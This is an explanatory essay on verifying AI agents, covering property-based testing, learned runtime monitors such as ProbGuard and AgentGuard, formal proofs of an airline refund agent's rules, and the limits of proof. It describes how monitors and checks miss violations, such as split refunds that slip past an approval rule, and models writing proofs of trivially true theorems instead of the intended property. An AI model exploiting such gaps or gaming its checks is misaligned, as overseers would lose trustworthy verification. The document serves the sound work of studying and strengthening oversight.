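Checking a run against the refund cap is easy, because a program only has to add up payments. A rule such as "the customer explicitly agreed to the change" is harder to check and may need a person or another language model to judge it. If the judge misses half of all violations, 1,000 passes are compatible with a failure rate of 0.6%. Mistakes in the test itself are also common. Claessen and Hughes found that their errors were split roughly evenly between the generators, the specifications and the programs under test.

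### Very low failure rates

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) applied the same formula to systems such as aircraft controls. A typical requirement is a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for an average of about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take about 114 years to produce a single failure, and one failure is too few for a reliable estimate.

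Butler and Finelli extrapolated from how much programs improve as developers fix bugs, using data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the failure rate per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as developers removed the first six bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take 340,000 years at ten tests a second.

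Butler and Finelli describe one exception. If a system rarely receives inputs but testers can run it quickly, they can test years' worth of inputs in days. A system with one input a month would need only 16 days of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. Agents are much slower to test. In the Agent-C experiments, Qwen3-32B took an average of 333 seconds per task without a monitor, so the 29,956 runs in the table above would take about 115 days if run one after another, or just over a day on 100 machines.

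If the airline can tolerate one wrong refund in 10,000 conversations, tests can show with reasonable effort that its refund agent is reliable enough, as long as the premises hold. The argument matters more for agents whose errors could kill someone or destroy a company's data. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* similarly concludes that only relatively modest claims of reliability can be scientifically justified for software in general.

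### Why a fault can survive testing

Property-based tests can miss a fault because the generator never produces the input that triggers it. Suppose the refund tool accepts negative amounts, but the generator produces only positive ones. If the agent "refunds" −$500, the monitor's check passes and its recorded total falls by $500. If the payment service ignores negative refunds, the agent can later pay out $500 too much. More runs of the same generator won't reveal this fault. To find it, a tester has to think of negative amounts or let the generator choose from every value the tool accepts.

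Other faults survive because the agent can respond differently to the same input. If it mishandles a particular complaint 2% of the time, a test that runs the complaint once will pass 98% of the time. Generating a wider range of inputs doesn't help, because the test already includes the complaint that triggers the fault. The tester has to run that case 149 times for a 95% chance of seeing it fail. With a fixed budget, these repetitions leave fewer runs for new cases. Running many different cases once each is better for estimating the overall failure rate, while repetition makes more sense for the few cases where a failure would be very serious.

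A test also has to stop, which makes liveness properties hard to check. Suppose the tester ends each run after 50 calls, and in one run the agent has paid a refund but hasn't sent the notice. The notice might have been the next call, or the agent might have continued its lookups forever. The tester could miss a fault by passing the run or raise a false alarm by failing it. Claessen and Hughes acknowledge that QuickCheck can't observe that a program will never finish.

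One remedy is to test a safety property instead. Claessen and Hughes wanted to check that two infinite lists were equal, but the comparison would never have ended, so they tested whether the first n elements were equal for random values of n. For the airline, the two-call deadline for the notice serves the same purpose. The deadline is stricter than the airline's actual rule, so an agent that sends its notices late may fail the test without breaking that rule.

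### When testing amounts to proof

If a program is deterministic and has a finite number of possible inputs, testing a property on all of them proves whether it holds. The airline's agent as a whole has far too many possible inputs for this. If its language model has a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible messages of 100 fragments. But some parts of the system have few enough inputs to test them all.

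The monitor's decision about a refund depends on the total refunded so far and the proposed amount. For an $800 ticket, in whole dollars, both can range from 0 to 800, giving 801 × 801 = 641,601 combinations. A computer can check all of them in moments to confirm that the monitor never permits a refund that would bring the total above $800. This establishes the step in the invariance argument, and since the total starts at zero, the cap holds after any number of such refunds. The result covers only refunds that run one at a time and amounts within the tested range, so the refund tool must reject all other amounts, including negative ones.

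Testers can take the same approach to the software around the language model. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) describes tests that replace the model with *mocks*, stand-ins that return fixed responses, to make every run reproducible. With six tools and fixed arguments, there are 9,330 possible sequences of one to five calls. If the simulated tools are also deterministic, the airline can run every sequence and prove that its monitor enforces the rules for all of them, whichever one a real model produces. The proof doesn't extend to a sixth call or to other arguments. The paper's evaluation is qualitative, so it gives no figures on how many faults such tests find.

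### What tests can find that a proof misses

A proof about a plan or a state machine applies to a model of the system. A test can include the actual language model, monitor and tools, so it can reveal that an assumption behind the proof is false. Suppose the airline's proof assumes that one refund call causes at most one payment, but the payment service repeats a payment when its network is slow. No check of the plan will find this. A test against the service's trial environment may find it, but a test with a simulated service won't if the simulator's author made the same assumption.

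In their work on hardware circuits, Claessen and Hughes used a theorem prover to verify circuits of particular sizes and QuickCheck to generate test inputs of many sizes. The random tests often showed that they had forgotten to define the circuit for some size. The tests were also fast enough to catch obvious mistakes before they ran the slower theorem prover.

Lee, Wu and Kim (2026) compared the two methods more systematically in *Agentic Proof and Property-Based Testing via Property-Templates in Data-Intensive Computing*. They had language models propose 400 properties of Apache Spark, a system for processing large datasets. AI agents then tried to prove each property about a formal model of Spark and to write a test for it on the real software. The agents produced 136 proofs, and 130 properties had both a proof and a passing test. When a test found a counterexample to a proved property,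 the formal model didn't match Spark's real behaviour. A passing test without a proof was harder to interpret, because the formal model covers only part of Spark.

Such a mismatch can be small. One false property from the study states that Python's and Spark's functions for removing spaces from the ends of a text give the same result. They agree on ordinary spaces, but Spark's leaves some other Unicode spaces in place. A generator that produces only English text with ordinary spaces would never expose the difference.

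### Property-based tests and AI agents

Most recent work on this subject uses agents to write property-based tests for ordinary software. Few published studies seem to test an agent itself with randomly generated cases. AgentAssay and the work on structural testing come close, but AgentAssay's statistics come from repeated runs of one scenario, and the structural tests rely on fixed responses. Xavier and colleagues generated random traces from workflow graphs, but the traces missed a violation that a full search found.

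Coding agents have a mixed record as test writers. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026) describes Agentic-PBT, a set of instructions that has a coding agent find properties in Python code and its documentation, write tests, run them and report bugs. Before reporting a failure, the agent must consider whether the code is meant to have the property. Agentic-PBT's developers reviewed 50 reports from the 80% that a language model had ranked highest, and judged 28 to be real bugs and 22 to be false alarms.

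A false alarm wastes some of a developer's time, but a test that checks the wrong property can hide a fault. When Lee, Wu and Kim let language models write tests for given properties without a template, 22 of the tests checked something other than the intended property. With templates that fixed the structure of each test, only one did. In an earlier trial, GPT-5.5 wrote 100 tests for Spark without a template, and none varied the sequence of operations around the property. An airline that asked a model for "a property-based test of the refund cap" could receive a test that varies the amounts but always issues a single refund.

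### Monitors that learn from past runs

The monitors for the refund cap block a call when it would break a rule, but for some risks this is too late. For example, a household robot might be forbidden to leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Leaving is harmless at first, but after nine minutes the robot may not have time to return. *ProbGuard* (Wang et al., 2025) uses records of past runs to predict such violations.

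ProbGuard reduces each situation to a few true-or-false facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of these facts is a state. ProbGuard counts how often each state led to another in the recorded runs and turns the counts into probabilities. The result is a *Markov chain*, a model in which the chances of the next state depend only on the current one. During a new run, ProbGuard looks up the probability that a run in the current state will stay safe, and intervenes if that probability is below a threshold.

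A small example from the airline shows the calculation. Suppose past runs reached the state "partly refunded, another refund requested" 200 times. In 180 cases the agent closed the task correctly, in 16 it looked something up and returned to the same state, and in 4 it refunded too much. If x is the probability of eventually refunding too much, then

x = 4/200 + (16/200)x, so x ≈ 2.2%

The probability of staying safe is 97.8%, so ProbGuard would intervene if the threshold were 99% and let the agent continue if it were 90%.

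ProbGuard's formal guarantee concerns the accuracy of this estimate. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of recorded runs, the estimated probability of staying safe differs from the true one by at most ε:

Pr(|estimate − true value| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

Wang and Wei calculate how many runs this requires for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. They get 530 to 100,000 runs for household tasks and, under a weaker version of the guarantee, 185 to 1,016 for a driving simulator. Their experiments used 30 runs per task or scenario, so the guarantee didn't apply to them. They acknowledge this and say they wanted to find out whether the monitor is useful with little data. Even with enough runs, an error of 0.1 is large. If the true probability of staying safe is 82%, the estimate may be 92%, in which case a monitor with a 90% threshold won't intervene.

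The household tests used GPT-4o-mini as the agent. ProbGuard either stopped the agent or added a warning to its prompt:

| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| warning | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Stopping the agent at the strictest threshold prevented nearly all unsafe runs, but the agent completed only about one task in ten. The warning was a better compromise and cut unsafe runs by 65%, but the agent can ignore a warning, and 14% of runs were still unsafe. Dantas and colleagues cite the 65% figure when they call runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules on agents.

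In the driving simulator, ProbGuard warned of all seven violations in the test. With a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe drives, and its average warning came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violation, depending on the scenario. With a threshold of 0.7, the longest average warning rose to 38.66 seconds, but ProbGuard also raised an alarm on every safe drive. A monitor that raises an alarm on every drive can warn early without being able to predict danger, so the longer warning time is little evidence that ProbGuard can predict it.

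Like the bound for passed tests, ProbGuard's estimates depend on new runs resembling the recorded ones. Suppose 30 recorded visits to a state never led to a violation. ProbGuard normally adds one to the count of every move that its designers consider possible, so that unseen moves don't get a probability of zero. If three moves are possible, the unseen violation gets 1/33, or about 3%. That number comes entirely from the added count, and 30 independent visits without a violation are compatible with a rate of up to 9.5%. For the driving tests, Wang and Wei used the raw frequencies, which give unseen moves a probability of zero. An attacker, a new model or a different kind of customer could make either estimate wrong.

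The Markov assumption can also fail. Suppose all four excess refunds in the airline example happened after a payment had timed out. The chain assigns every customer in that state the same 2.2% risk, although the risk is much higher after a timeout and perhaps zero otherwise. Adding "the last payment timed out" as another fact would fix this, but it can double the number of states and leave fewer recorded visits to each. Wang and Wei acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover a poor choice of facts.

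In *AgentGuard*, Koohestani (2025) proposes a monitor that keeps learning while the agent runs. It uses a *Markov decision process*, which separates the agent's choice of action from the action's random outcome. For a program-repair agent, running the tests is a choice, and whether they pass is an outcome. AgentGuard updates the outcome frequencies after each observed step, and a model checker periodically calculates figures such as the probability of a successful repair. AgentGuard can then alert a person or trigger an automatic response.

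Koohestani uses the maximum probability of success to predict whether the agent will fix a bug. In a Markov decision process, this maximum assumes the best possible choice at every step, so a real agent may do worse. The maximum is more useful for a safety rule, because the maximum probability of a violation accounts for even the worst choices, as long as the agent has tried those actions before and the recorded outcomes are typical.

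AgentGuard is a proof of concept without measured results, and Koohestani concedes that it can't prove anything about paths it hasn't observed. If the airline's agent has never received two refund requests at once, AgentGuard's model contains no path to the overpayment they could cause. Continuous learning would add that path after the first such overpayment. A monitor that reserves the money before each payment works better for the refund cap, because it doesn't have to estimate how often the agent makes mistakes. Learned monitors are more useful for risks such as the unattended stove, where no single action breaks the rule and the danger depends on what the agent usually does next.

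## The assumptions behind a proof about an agent

Suppose the airline's plan passes its static check, and a manager concludes that the agent's actions are safe. That conclusion needs more than the check. It also depends on five premises:

1. The formal rules express what the airline wants.
2. The model that the checker examined matches the real agent.
3. The tools do what their contracts promise.
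4. The agent follows the plan, or a monitor checks every call.
5. The checker works correctly.

If the airline were 95% sure of each premise, and the possible errors were independent, it could be only about 77% sure of all five. Engineers can test or enforce much of what the last four require. It is harder to check that the formal rules match the airline's intentions, because no program can look those up.

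### Two refunds of $400

A customer has paid $800 for a reservation and hasn't flown. The agent cancels the reservation, and the customer asks for the money in two halves:

| Call | Does rule 2 require approval? | Total refunded |
|---|---|---|
| refund $400 | no, because $400 is not above $500 | $400 |
| refund $400 | no, for the same reason | $800 |
| notify the customer | – | $800 |

Rule 4 also holds, because the total equals the amount paid. As with the two $310 refunds on R7, neither a static check nor a monitor will report a violation, yet the airline pays out the full $800 without any employee's approval.

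The obvious repair is to compare $500 with the running total instead of the single refund:

for every refund r with total(r) > 500 there is an approval a with a.step < r.step and a.rid = r.rid

Here total(r) is the sum of all refunds on the reservation up to and including r. The second refund brings it to $800, so the agent now needs approval. But the new rule still has a gap. If an employee approves a second refund of only $110, which brings the total to $510, that approval also covers a later refund of the remaining $290. To prevent this, each approval has to state an amount, and the total must stay within it. The original sentence also doesn't settle whether a family with two $400 reservations has one total or two, so whoever writes the formula has to ask the airline.

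A solver can help find such gaps. The airline could ask for a trace that obeys all four rules, refunds more than $500 on one reservation and contains no approval, and the solver would return a split refund. But somebody has to think of the question first. The airline can also keep a list of good and bad traces and, whenever the rules change, check that they accept the good ones and reject the bad ones. Including "approve after deploying" as a bad trace would have exposed the mistake in Agentproof's deployment policy.

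### Rules that never apply

"Every refund above $500 has an earlier approval" is true of any trace without a refund above $500. Logicians call this *vacuous* truth. It is often harmless, since an agent that makes only small refunds does obey the rule, but it can hide a mistake. Suppose someone writes the limit as 50,000, thinking the refund tool takes amounts in cents, when it actually takes dollars. The rule then applies only to refunds above $50,000, and the airline sells no tickets that expensive, so every plan passes. Misspelling the tool's name in the rule has the same effect.

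Contradictory assumptions are worse, because anything follows from a contradiction. If one line of the lookup tool's contract specifies an amount of at least zero and another specifies a negative amount, a solver can prove any rule about what happens after the lookup. Soteria would catch this because it requires every state of a plan to be possible for some combination of values.

To detect a vacuous rule, a developer can replace its requirement with something impossible:

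for every refund r, r.amount > 500 ⇒ false

If the checker can still prove this, the plan contains no refund that the rule covers. In that case, a developer who knows the plan allows a $620 refund has found a mistake.

### Translating policies into formulas

Companies write their policies in ordinary language, and language models increasingly translate them into formal language. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) is the source of the often-cited figures of 24.8% and 34.2%. In its benchmark, a model reads descriptions of planning problems, such as rearranging towers of blocks, and writes each one in PDDL. A program then turns the model's version and the correct version into graphs, adds every fact that the goal implies, and tests whether the graphs have the same structure. Two files that look different can therefore count as equivalent.

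A parser could read 96.1% of GPT-4o's files, and 94.4% described a problem that a planner could solve, but only 24.8% described the right problem. The best result, 34.2%, came from Gemma 2 27B after extra training on the benchmark's training data. These figures are dated, since they come from 2024 models, and they cover only three toy domains. Many of the errors came from models declaring object types in domains that don't use them, and accuracy rose considerably when the researchers ignored that mistake. Still, the gap between 94.4% and 24.8% shows that a planner accepting a file is weak evidence that the file describes the right problem.

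A solver can also miss a mistranslated rule. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) gives an example in which reversing a "greater than" sign leaves the solver's verdict unchanged. If a translator made this mistake in the airline's second rule, the rule would require approval for refunds *below* $500. Each version of the rule has traces that obey it, so a solver that only tests whether a rule can be satisfied reports that both can.

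Recent papers report much higher accuracy. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) has several generators translate the same sentence into temporal logic on finite traces. It then compares the candidates as automata and uses differences in their meaning to guide the generators towards one formula. It reached 96.4% and 100% on two strict test sets. Before the evaluation, however, the researchers had removed 48.43% of the benchmark data because of ambiguities and inconsistencies. That is reasonable for measuring translation, since an ambiguous sentence has no single correct formula, but an airline has to apply its policy even where the wording is ambiguous. On driving laws, the main difficulty was that the formal language lacked terms for facts that the laws mention. Soteria's formulas similarly can't refer to a customer's consent.

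An, Bayless and colleagues describe ARc, a commercial service from Amazon Web Services, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. ARc checks a chatbot's statements, rather than an agent's tool calls, against a company's policy, but it faces the same translation problem. A language model first turns the policy into logical rules. Experts can review the rules in structured English and try them on test cases that a solver generates. Several models then independently translate each of the chatbot's statements into logic, and a solver compares the translations. By default, all the translations must agree before ARc tests whether the statement follows from the policy.

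In the paper's example, a park offers senior discounts and cut-price credits. A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season, and the chatbot says she doesn't have enough money. ARc finds a combination of discount and credits that costs about $35.34 including tax. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1 both judged the chatbot's answer correct.

An and colleagues report "soundness" above 99%, but they define the word differently from the literature on static checks. They subtract from 100% the share of *all* decisions in which the service wrongly approves a statement. On a test with 1,689 statements, the results were:

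| Method | Valid statements approved | Invalid statements approved | Soundness as defined |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, three translations must agree | 169 of 1,131 | 10 of 558 | 99.4% |
| ARc, one translation | 317 of 1,131 | 27 of 558 | 98.4% |
| Three language models as judges, all must agree | 366 of 1,131 | 30 of 558 | 98.2% |

A service that rejected everything would score 100% on this measure. The error rate among approvals is more relevant to someone who acts on them. Of ARc's 179 approvals, 10 were wrong, or 5.6%, compared with 7.8% with one translation and 7.6% with the three judges. Requiring agreement therefore made approvals somewhat more reliable, but ARc approved only 15% of the valid statements. That may suit a company for which a wrong approval is very expensive, though an approval still falls far short of proving that a statement is right.

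Other researchers try to guard against errors in the translation itself. Quansah and Bonnah's *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) translates English into an intermediate form, from which a fixed mapping produces the temporal formula without changing its structure. The step from English to the intermediate form can still introduce a misreading. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett have a model formalize a statement, translate the formula back into English and formalize it again. A formal tool then tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. They tried this on the Texas transportation code and the Texas parks and wildlife code. Agreement between the formulas is useful evidence, but both can have the same fault. If the first formula omits "on the same reservation", the English version and the second formula will probably omit it too.

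Probably none of these methods would find the split refund, because the gap is in the airline's own sentence and a faithful translation preserves it.

### Specifications written by models

A model can also write a specification from a description of what a program should do. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 164 short programming problems. In one, the program must sort the elements at every third position of a list and leave the rest alone. A good specification requires that the output has the same elements as the input, that the other positions don't change, and that the elements at every third position are in order. Without the first requirement, a program could put a zero at every third position and still satisfy the specification.

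The COINS test checks a specification against pairs of inputs and outputs. The specification passes only if a model can prove that it accepts the correct pairs. It fails if a model can prove that it accepts any of the wrong pairs, which come from deliberately altered programs. Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote specifications that passed for 28.05% of the problems, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so for 1.22%.

These scores partly measure how hard the proofs are. When the team tried reference specifications written by experts, the best model completed the proofs for all the correct pairs on only 50 of the 164 problems. Gemini's own specifications passed on 46, or 28%. The share of good specifications may be much higher than that, and Yang and colleagues treat a failed proof as inconclusive.

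For now, people have to read the formulas. He and colleagues had a model draft Soteria's rules and tool contracts, then inspected them by hand. They also went through each policy clause by clause to check that every enforceable rule about changing data had at least one formula. This took a few hours for each of three domains, which had between 24 and 41 formulas each. Such a review is good at finding missing rules but less reliable at finding wrong ones, as the team's later corrections show.

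### Proofs of the wrong statement

If a model writes both a theorem and its proof, it can make the theorem too easy. In their study of Apache Spark, Lee and colleagues use the term *proof hallucination* for a proof that compiles but doesn't establish the intended property. For example, the agent's version of a property about a function that joins three columns of data used the same column three times, so the two sides of the equation matched trivially. Other proofs established statements of the form "P or not P".

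In these cases Lean, the study's proof checker, correctly verified true theorems, but they were the wrong ones to prove. Without templates, 17 of 107 compiled proofs (16%) were hallucinated. With templates that fixed most of the theorem's structure, 7 of 143 (5%) were. The researchers found the hallucinated proofs by reading every compiled proof, because the compiler accepts trivial theorems as well as useful ones.

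If an airline lets a model state its own theorem, the model might prove something trivially true, such as that every refund either has an approval or doesn't. The safest remedy is for a person to write the theorem, or at least read it and the definitions it uses, before the model starts on the proof. Meijer's proposal that agents submit proofs with their workflows needs the same precaution.

### A model that leaves something out

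A static check examines a graph or a set of formulas, so an edge that an extractor misses, or a subtler mismatch, can invalidate the result. Lee and colleagues describe a proof that if you take the negative numbers from a list and remove every number that also appears in the original list, nothing remains. This is true of every list in the formal model, but a property-based test found a counterexample in Spark, where the whole list can be missing.

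The airline can look for mismatches by replaying recorded traces through its graph. If the agent made a call that no edge allows, the graph is incomplete. A replay with no mismatches is weaker evidence that the graph is complete, because the agent may not have used a missing edge yet.

### Tools that break their contracts

Soteria drafts tool contracts from the tools' written descriptions and the types of their inputs and outputs. If a description is out of date, the contract may be false, and a proof that relies on the contract may be worthless.

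Soteria's monitor can detect a broken contract only after the call, and only from what the tool reports. If the cancel tool returns "cancelled" even though the reservation system rejected the change, the contract appears to hold. The airline can catch this by looking up the reservation again after every cancellation. It can also run property-based tests of each tool against its contract, and repeat them whenever the supplier changes the tool.

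### Changes between the check and the action

Strict plan enforcement keeps the agent on the verified plan, and a monitor with complete mediation can block calls that break a safety rule. But the facts can change after the agent checks them. Suppose a check at 9:00 returns "not flown" for reservation R7. The flight leaves at 9:10, and the agent cancels the reservation at 9:30. The trace still obeys the airline's first rule, which requires only that an earlier check returned "not flown".

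The airline could make each check expire after a minute, which would shorten the gap but not eliminate it. Having the cancel tool read the flown status and cancel the reservation in one atomic database operation would be better.

### Errors in the checker

Soteria's guarantee relies on the software that translates plans into Dafny, on Dafny itself and on the Z3 solver. A fault in any of them could let a bad plan pass. A published soundness argument doesn't rule this out: Agentproof has one, but its printed automaton accepts a plan that refunds a customer and never sends the notice.

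Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq reduce the risk by having a small program, the *kernel*, recheck every step of a finished proof, so a fault in the much larger software that searches for proofs can't produce a false theorem. But the kernel doesn't check whether the plan was translated correctly. To test the translation and the checking together, a developer can plant known violations in a hundred plans, such as swapping the cancellation with the check for whether the flight has been flown, and see whether the checker rejects them all.

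For most companies, this is probably the least worrying of the five premises. Many other people use Dafny and Z3 and report bugs in them, but only the airline can find errors in its own rules.

### How far proof can reach

Researchers disagree about how much proof can do for AI safety. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that the only way to guarantee control of very powerful AI is to build systems that provably meet requirements set by people, because even a superintelligent system can't do what is mathematically impossible. Like Meijer, they would have AI find the proofs and simple programs check them.

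*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a framework with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a proof that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee can be quantitative, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm.

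Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs need complete symbolic rules, which physics, chemistry and biology don't provide for realistic situations. Even with such rules, it would be very hard to measure the starting conditions accurately enough. He is therefore extremely skeptical that formal verification will soon give strong guarantees against the major threats from AI. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a maintainer of the property-based testing library Hypothesis, argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that relying on verification alone may not make AI safe.

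Dickson's objection has little force against a proof of the airline's refund cap, because the cap concerns numbers in a database, the rules of arithmetic are complete, and the starting total is known to be zero. The objection matters more for the rule about used tickets. If a gate scanner fails to record a passenger, the proof still holds for the recorded status, but the agent may cancel a used ticket. For an AI that flies a drone or designs proteins, most of the safety claim is about the physical world.

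Advocates of proof can reply that a world model doesn't have to be exact if its errors are on the safe side. A proof might show that a drone stays out of a forbidden zone in any wind up to 60 km/h, without predicting the actual wind. This works for some engineering problems, although the proof doesn't cover stronger gusts or a broken rotor, and only measurements can show how likely those are. It is much harder to imagine a cautious but still useful model of everything a new protein might do in the human body.

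Digital systems avoid most of these problems, but they still need the right specification. *Position* (2026), a paper on combining neural networks with symbolic checkers, argues that a sound checker should make the final decision even when a language model translates the problem and proposes the solution. If a learned judge decides instead, soundness is only probabilistic. This is a strong argument for using a checker once the formula is right, but even a sound checker would approve the two $400 refunds under the airline's original rules.

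### How certain the published findings are

The evidence about verifying agents is also weaker than many individual papers suggest. Dantas and colleagues rated nine principal claims from their 38 studies with GRADE, a system that medical researchers use to grade evidence:

| Claim | Evidence | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| No agent scores above 60% on a broad safety benchmark | one benchmark, 16 agents | Moderate |
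| Over 90% of translations into temporal logic are grammatically correct | at least four studies | Moderate |
| 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL have the right meaning | one benchmark | Very Low |
| Runtime enforcement achieves full compliance in closed domains | two studies | Very Low |
| Graph checks find structural defects in under a second | one study | Very Low |
| A probabilistic monitor warns up to 15.84 seconds ahead without false alarms | one study | Very Low |
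| Enforcement lowers the safe success rate | one study | Very Low |
| Self-criticism by a language model improves plans by about 20% | one study | Very Low |
| 86% of proofs succeed with Dafny as an intermediate language | one study | Very Low |

Each claim starts at High and drops one level for each type of weakness. The seven claims rated Very Low all lost three levels for the same reasons: the studies had limitations, such as testing only one family of models or not reporting how much results varied between runs; the tasks were narrow or simulated; and the figures were imprecise, usually because they came from a single study. Very Low means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one.

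The ratings apply to measurements, not theorems. The claim that a monitor lets agents finish their work safely needs repeated testing, whereas a proof that a monitor maintains the refund cap doesn't become more certain when a second laboratory repeats it. A better rating also doesn't make a claim more relevant. The benchmark behind the 60% figure dates from 2024, so it can't show how current agents perform, and a grammatically correct formula can still have the wrong meaning.

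Dantas and colleagues report several weaknesses in their own review. GRADE normally starts observational studies at Low, and by that standard both Moderate ratings would be one level lower. A single reviewer selected the 38 studies. When three of them repeated the search in September 2026, they found only 13 of those studies, along with 11 papers that all three considered eligible but the review had missed. Ten of the 11 were already available at the time of the original search. The three also agreed that three of the included papers, on translation into temporal logic, didn't meet the review's criteria because they don't involve agents' plans. One of the two Moderate ratings depends largely on those papers.
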